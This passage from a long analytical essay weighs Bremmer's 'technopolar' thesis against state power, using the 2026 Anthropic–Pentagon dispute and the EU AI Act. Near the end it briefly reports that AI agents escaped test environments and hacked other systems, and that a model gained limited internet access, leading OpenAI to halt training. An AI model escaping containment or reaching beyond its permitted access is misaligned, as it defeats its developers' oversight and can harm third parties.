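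He also argues from history. About fifty years earlier, the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye drew attention to the power of multinational corporations, but decades of research then found that these corporations had not transformed world politics. This can't show that Bremmer is wrong, because technology companies may really be different, as he insists, but it puts the burden of proof on him.

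Some of Drezner's examples have held up better than others. He cited Meta's collapsing share price as a sign that corporate power is fleeting, but by early 2024 the price had reached a new high. The European Union did eventually fine Musk's company €120 million in December 2025. Later that month the US government barred Breton from entering the country, so Musk had gained powerful protection against Brussels, but that protection came from a state.

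Bremmer gave his best answer to critics in a 2025 piece for GZERO Media that otherwise revised much of his thesis. He wrote that the EU had passed two large digital laws, American regulators had sued, and India, South Africa and Brazil had cracked down on platforms, yet none of this "changed who writes the rules of the digital world". He means the rules that users encounter every day. For example, a law can require a platform to remove illegal posts and publish its reasons while still leaving the company to design the feed.

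### A false choice

Alex Pentland of MIT thought Walt and Bremmer were both asking the wrong question. In a comment the Boston Global Forum printed beneath the extracts from Walt, he called the choice between states and technology "a false dichotomy". He argued that technology changes who has wealth and the ability "to sense and act", and that some states seize those abilities, as do terrorists, trading companies and financial institutions. He added that without its strength in technology, China would matter far less abroad and could not govern so completely at home. This counts against Walt as much as Bremmer, since some of the state power Walt would bet on comes from things companies build. By 2025, Bremmer had moved most of the way to Pentland's position, describing a fusion of state and company power.

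In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) place Bremmer among the scholars who describe technology firms as quasi-sovereign, and object that such work tends to treat states and companies as natural enemies. They instead classify dealings between governments and AI developers by which side acts and whether the action strengthens or weakens the other. A government can strengthen a company with subsidies or protection from antitrust law, and weaken it with export controls or compulsory audits. A company can strengthen a government by supplying surveillance and military technology, and weaken it by refusing orders, threatening to move abroad or keeping the details of a model secret.

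The complaint is a bit unfair to Bremmer, whose "national champions" are by definition companies that side with governments. But each future he describes has one settled balance of power, while Singh and Reuel's account allows for a company that arms its government and fights regulation in the same year.

The Upheaval, a newsletter on political change, found the essay thought-provoking but doubted that the globalist future was an alternative to rivalry between states. On its reading, an elite centred on America wants open digital markets, while one centred on China wants national champions. Apple and Google are both American companies. Bremmer would probably reply that Europe gains influence as a rule-maker in this future, and that American companies have not welcomed its rules.

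### Authority that a state could take back

Bremmer and his critics agree that capable states could overrule technology companies and often don't. They disagree about whether a company that sets the rules in the meantime is sovereign. Under the strict definition, no company is sovereign where a capable state has jurisdiction. Bremmer's argument depends on a looser definition, under which the sovereign is whoever actually makes the rules people live by.

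There is a decent case for the looser one. If a government depends on a company so heavily that using its power over the company would hurt it badly, that power may be nominal. But a government may leave a company alone either because it is too weak to act or because the company has already done what the government wanted, as Apple did with the Koran app. Counting how seldom states intervene can't distinguish between the two. The useful cases are those where a government clearly wanted something and the company clearly did not. For example, when Brazil blocked X, the company gave way.

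Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once hinted that the company might leave the EU because of its regulations, but withdrew the threat within days. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues that OpenAI's sovereignty therefore amounts to the freedom to stay out of a market whose rules it dislikes. Her article on technology and the world order, *Comment la technologie redessine l’ordre mondial* (2026), opens with the word "technopolar" and cites Bremmer's essay for it. But she sides with Walt, quoting his question about which will still be here in a hundred years, Facebook or France.

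Bradford also explains why governments hold back. American technology companies present themselves as indispensable in the race with China, and legislators find that persuasive. Even the EU has begun to simplify its AI rules because it wants growth. The question for her is whether governments are willing to use their power against companies they need. Bremmer wrote nearly the same thing in his 2021 newsletter.

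Bremmer and Walt disagree partly because their predictions cover different periods. When the talk came out, Bremmer said in *The next global superpower* that companies would dominate the digital order "at least for the next few years", because governments were behind and no international institutions existed. Walt's prediction was about the next century. Both could easily be right, but companies have only a weak kind of sovereignty if their authority lasts only until governments catch up.

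Bremmer has also tended to offer evidence that technology companies have influence, when the dispute is about whether they have authority. In December 2021, GZERO Media reported, he challenged sceptics to say whether the US president or the chief executive of Meta would do more to affect the following year's midterm elections. But newspaper owners have also swayed elections without being called sovereign.

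### The term in later writing

Later writers tend to use "technopolar" to describe the problem but reach milder conclusions than Bremmer's. Csernatoni (2025), in *Corporate Geopolitics*, a commentary for the think tank Carnegie Europe, describes a technopolar world of "de facto sovereigns" but concludes that sovereignty is becoming a hybrid, in which states still legislate but often govern through companies. She wants governments to agree with companies in advance on what happens to critical digital services in a crisis, and to find more than one supplier. She and Bradford both repeat the story of Starlink and Crimea as if Musk had withdrawn a working service, an account his biographer corrected in 2023.

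Others avoid calling the companies sovereign. Wong, in *Big Tech*, calls them "global governors", whose platforms are so widespread that the companies govern beyond them as well. That word fits the evidence better than "sovereign", because a body can govern and still be overruled, as a city council can be by a national parliament. Bosoer, in *Between retreat and return*, finds no clear sign that the state is retreating, and points out that dependence on technology companies is one reason so many governments now demand "digital sovereignty". The United States is among the few that do not, probably because most of the companies are American.

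Writers on both sides often compare the size of companies and countries, usually badly. Bradford reports that Nvidia, the chip designer, was worth $4.5 trillion in January 2026, and that only three countries have a GDP above $5 trillion. But market value is what investors will pay for all of a company's future profits, while GDP is a single year's output. Comparing revenue is fairer. By Bradford's figures, six of the largest American technology companies together took in nearly $2 trillion in 2024. The US federal government collected about $4.9 trillion that year.

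In 2026 the argument is increasingly about AI developers. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that private AI labs "increasingly rival nation-states in power and reach", and advises Washington to build strong relationships with them without overstepping. Newman (2026), in *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, argues with middle powers such as Mark Carney's Canada in mind that private firms, not states, are writing the rules of the AI era. Bremmer's thesis is most plausible for these countries, because Ottawa can do little more to an American lab than shut it out of the Canadian market, whereas Washington could compel the lab if it chose to.

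## Which of the three futures has come closest, and where do AI developers fit?

Bremmer asked one question about AI in the talk, but within months he had made it a main subject. In August 2023, he and Mustafa Suleyman published *The AI Power Paradox* in *Foreign Affairs*, an essay on whether states could learn to govern AI before it was too late (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023). Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, and was then running Inflection AI, a start-up that trained its own models. He joined Microsoft in March 2024 to lead its consumer AI business. Microsoft is also GZERO Media's partner in the Global Stage event series.

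### A seat for the companies

Bremmer and Suleyman took their model from finance. The United States, China and Europe disagree about a great deal, but they cooperate in bodies such as the International Monetary Fund and the Financial Stability Board because a collapse would badly hurt them all. In *The AI power paradox*, a video about the essay, Bremmer called the equivalent for AI "techno-prudentialism", which means limiting risks to global stability without stifling innovation. He proposed three institutions. A scientific panel like the one on climate change would give everybody the same facts. A "geotechnology stability board" of governments and companies would respond to dangerous incidents. In the third, the US and Chinese governments and their top technology companies would discuss which capabilities were too dangerous to develop.

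The companies' role is the controversial part. Bremmer said they already "exert fundamental sovereignty" in AI, so any institution that governs it must include them, though not with equal votes. Eurasia Group went about as far in its brief of the same month, which says effective regulation will require giving the major firms a formal role in making the rules. Bremmer's main reason is that governments neither build nor understand the models. Another, which he gave in his 2025 summary for GZERO Media, is that rules for today's models would be out of date by the time anyone implemented them. He also wanted every developer included because he thought a system with gaps would fail.

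The obvious objection is that companies would be helping to write the limits on their own products. Finance is an awkward model because banks comment on the Financial Stability Board's drafts but do not belong to it. Its members are finance ministries, central banks, regulators and international bodies. Governments can also hire experts, as Britain did for its AI Security Institute, which tests new models. Denying companies an equal vote helps only a little, because a company that alone knows what its model can do will influence the result without voting. There is still a good case for consulting companies early and making them disclose what they know, but a weaker one for letting them help decide.

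One of the three institutions, a scientific panel on AI, now exists. A United Nations advisory body that included Bremmer recommended such a panel in 2024, and the General Assembly created it in August 2025. Its members serve as individual experts, so companies have no formal seat.

### Bremmer's revision of 2025

Bremmer (2025) wrote in *The Technopolar Paradox* that none of the three futures had quite arrived by May 2025. He thought he had correctly predicted that the companies would grow more powerful and that governments would fight back. He wrote that AI had widened the companies' lead because only a handful of firms have the computing power, data and engineers to build advanced systems, and only they understand most of what those systems can do.

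The globalists, companies that seek markets everywhere, had lost the most ground. Bremmer gave three causes: a populist backlash against globalisation, a push for secure supplies after the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and above all the rivalry between the United States and China. US restrictions on technology for China began with a few sensitive products and spread to cars, apps and fitness trackers. US subsidies required companies to build at home and leave China. Many firms moved some production to countries such as India, Mexico and Vietnam, but in April 2025 President Trump announced tariffs on allies as well. National champions such as Microsoft and Palantir, a data company that supplies the US military, did very well.

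Bremmer wrote that techno-utopians such as Elon Musk and the investor Peter Thiel had once hoped to make the state obsolete, but now wanted to capture it. One reason he gave was that AI, rockets and biotechnology need government support to grow. After helping to fund Trump's election, Musk ran the Department of Government Efficiency, which purged tens of thousands of civil servants. Bremmer concluded that the world was dividing between a "technopolar United States", where technology leaders increasingly shape national policy, and a China where the state has total control of its digital space. Most other countries would have to lean towards one or the other.

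This hybrid is a technology cold war in which the American government increasingly serves the companies, whereas in the talk's version both governments are in charge. The revision therefore depends on whether companies captured Washington, and much of Bremmer's evidence for that concerned Musk. Musk left the government at the end of May 2025, about two weeks after the essay appeared, and in June he quarrelled publicly with Trump, who threatened to cancel his contracts. Bremmer had allowed that the partnership might fray, but argued that a weakened civil service would still leave the state more dependent on private firms.

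### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, openly disagreed about who sets the limits on an AI model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the background. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. At that stage the Pentagon did not regard those limits as a security risk.

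In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that permitted "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers never anticipated when they wrote existing laws. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

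The dispute worsened after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. An Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether the forces had used Claude in the raid, a senior official said in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Anthropic called the inquiry routine, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's lead negotiator, took it as a warning that the software might refuse a task in the next operation. Fortune (2026) reported that he recalled "a whoa moment" when the Pentagon's leaders realised how much they depended on a single supplier.

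On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei until the 27th to agree. If Amodei did not, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose products might endanger its systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger and the second that it was indispensable. Amodei refused on the 26th.

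The next day Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, allowing six months for the Pentagon and others to phase them out. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He announced the designation and barred every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic. Literal enforcement of that ban could have threatened the company's survival, because it rents computing power from Amazon and Google, which are both military contractors.

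Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. It won in California in August. It lost 2–1 in Washington in September (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Associated Press, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) covers the Washington opinion more fully.

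| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement statute, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk the law covers | Sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Manipulation of a product by "any person", whatever the motive |
| Free speech | The government unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
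| Result | Designation set aside; Pentagon free to choose another supplier | Designation upheld |

The judges also differed on how much control Anthropic has. Judge Rita Lin in California found that the company cannot see the military's prompts, and cannot alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Its two limits were contractual, with no technical means of enforcement. The majority in Washington replied that Anthropic shapes every new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on models "trapped in amber". Both points are sound. Anthropic could not have stopped an operation in progress, but it could decide what the next model would do, which matters a lot because the field moves so fast.

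### Getting Claude out

Replacing Claude took the Pentagon about seven months. According to Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026), Palantir had used it to build parts of Maven, the military's platform for intelligence analysis and targeting. Two weeks after the designation, American forces were still using Anthropic's products in operations in Iran. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month just to start the transition. According to Scientific American, engineers had to remove each integration separately, and any replacement needed security approval before it could run on classified systems.

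The Pentagon's self-imposed 180-day limit ran out at the start of September. On 10 September, Michael said that about 90 per cent of the work had moved, including everything on Maven (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By mid-October, Palantir's technology chief had said that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models and that the change had not hampered operations (Belfiore (2026), in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*).

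OpenAI had announced its own deal within hours of the break in February. Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and found Grok, from Musk's company xAI, much faster than either. Michael and Palantir both had reasons to say the switch went well. But Michael also admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute.

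The designation that the Washington court upheld remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, reports that seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to the rehearing, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

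### Who won?

Most of this episode supports Bremmer's critics. The government disliked Anthropic's rule, removed the company and found others willing to work without the rule. Walt had argued that states can cut off a company's supplies, and Hegseth tried something close to that. A court blocked the widest version of his order, but courts are also part of the state. Amodei himself wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, pointed out that any company replacing Anthropic would now have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label.

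Bremmer can point to the military's dependence on Anthropic. The strongest military in the world needed months to replace this one supplier, and fought a war with its product in the meantime. The government also did not get what it first asked for. Hegseth never carried out his threat to compel Anthropic, which kept both its limits, though it lost the customer. In April, while the ban was in force, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, Anthropic's new model with advanced hacking abilities. News reports said the National Security Agency had begun to use it. Judge Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

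The America First Policy Institute, which sided with the government, made an argument that sounds much like Bremmer's. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, it says that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no harm. Unlike Bremmer, the institute wants the state to remove such suppliers, which the state could do in this case.

It could do so because the other developers had accepted its terms. Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised these concerns. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on the same two limits, Hegseth would have had to accept those limits, compel the companies by law or go without the best models. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, but both companies kept supplying the Pentagon. So the dispute shows that the government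 can defeat one AI developer, but what it could do against all of them is untested.

### The three futures in late 2026

Of the three futures, the technology cold war has come closest. Its first condition, that the US and Chinese governments exert much more power over the digital world, has been met. The US government decides which chips American companies may sell to China. In December 2025 Trump let Nvidia sell its H200, a fairly advanced AI chip, there in return for a quarter of the revenue. Nvidia had lobbied hard for access, but Trump set the terms. In September 2026 US security agencies accused six Chinese developers of training their models on the outputs of American ones on an industrial scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The accusation is a sign of rivalry, but also a sign that the two countries' digital worlds are still quite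 closely connected.

The second condition, that companies align with their own government, holds in China but only partly in the United States. The two governments are also discussing AI. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that after meeting President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. An earlier summit had produced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. This is roughly the third institution Bremmer and Suleyman wanted, except that they had hoped to include the companies.

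Europe offers the best evidence for a digital global order, in which companies keep worldwide businesses and compete with governments for influence. American developers sell there, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect their general-purpose models, restrict the models' sale and fine the developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission can regulate what the companies sell in Europe but has little power over the riskiest work they do before selling it.

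The best evidence for a technopolar order is that AI companies are deciding for themselves when to halt training and debating how capable AI should be allowed to become. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company itself decided to halt training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after one of them gained limited access to the internet. In late November, OpenAI's leaders proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and suggested measuring this by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied within days that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

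Yet the same companies are asking for more government. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. Companies that expected to replace the state would be unlikely to ask it for a veto. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Bremmer's proposal to give companies a formal role had already drawn the same objection. Sacks has a point, since the companies are writing the first draft of the rules, but several of the proposed rules would take up Anthropic's time and money, and a refusal to legislate would leave the decisions with the companies.

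Segal's judgement that private labs increasingly rival states is right about knowledge and pace, since no government could have built these models or could easily check the companies' claims about them. It is much less convincing about coercion, as Anthropic's experience shows.

Eurasia Group has come to give somewhat more weight to state power. Its list of top risks for 2026, published that January, included "state capitalism with American characteristics", a warning about a president who directs private companies. That is nearly the reverse of the corporate capture Bremmer had described eight months earlier. Eurasia Group also warned in the list that AI developers under pressure to make money would repeat what social media companies had done to their users. Bremmer had told the TED audience to worry most about advertising models, and OpenAI said in January 2026 that it would begin testing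 advertisements in ChatGPT.
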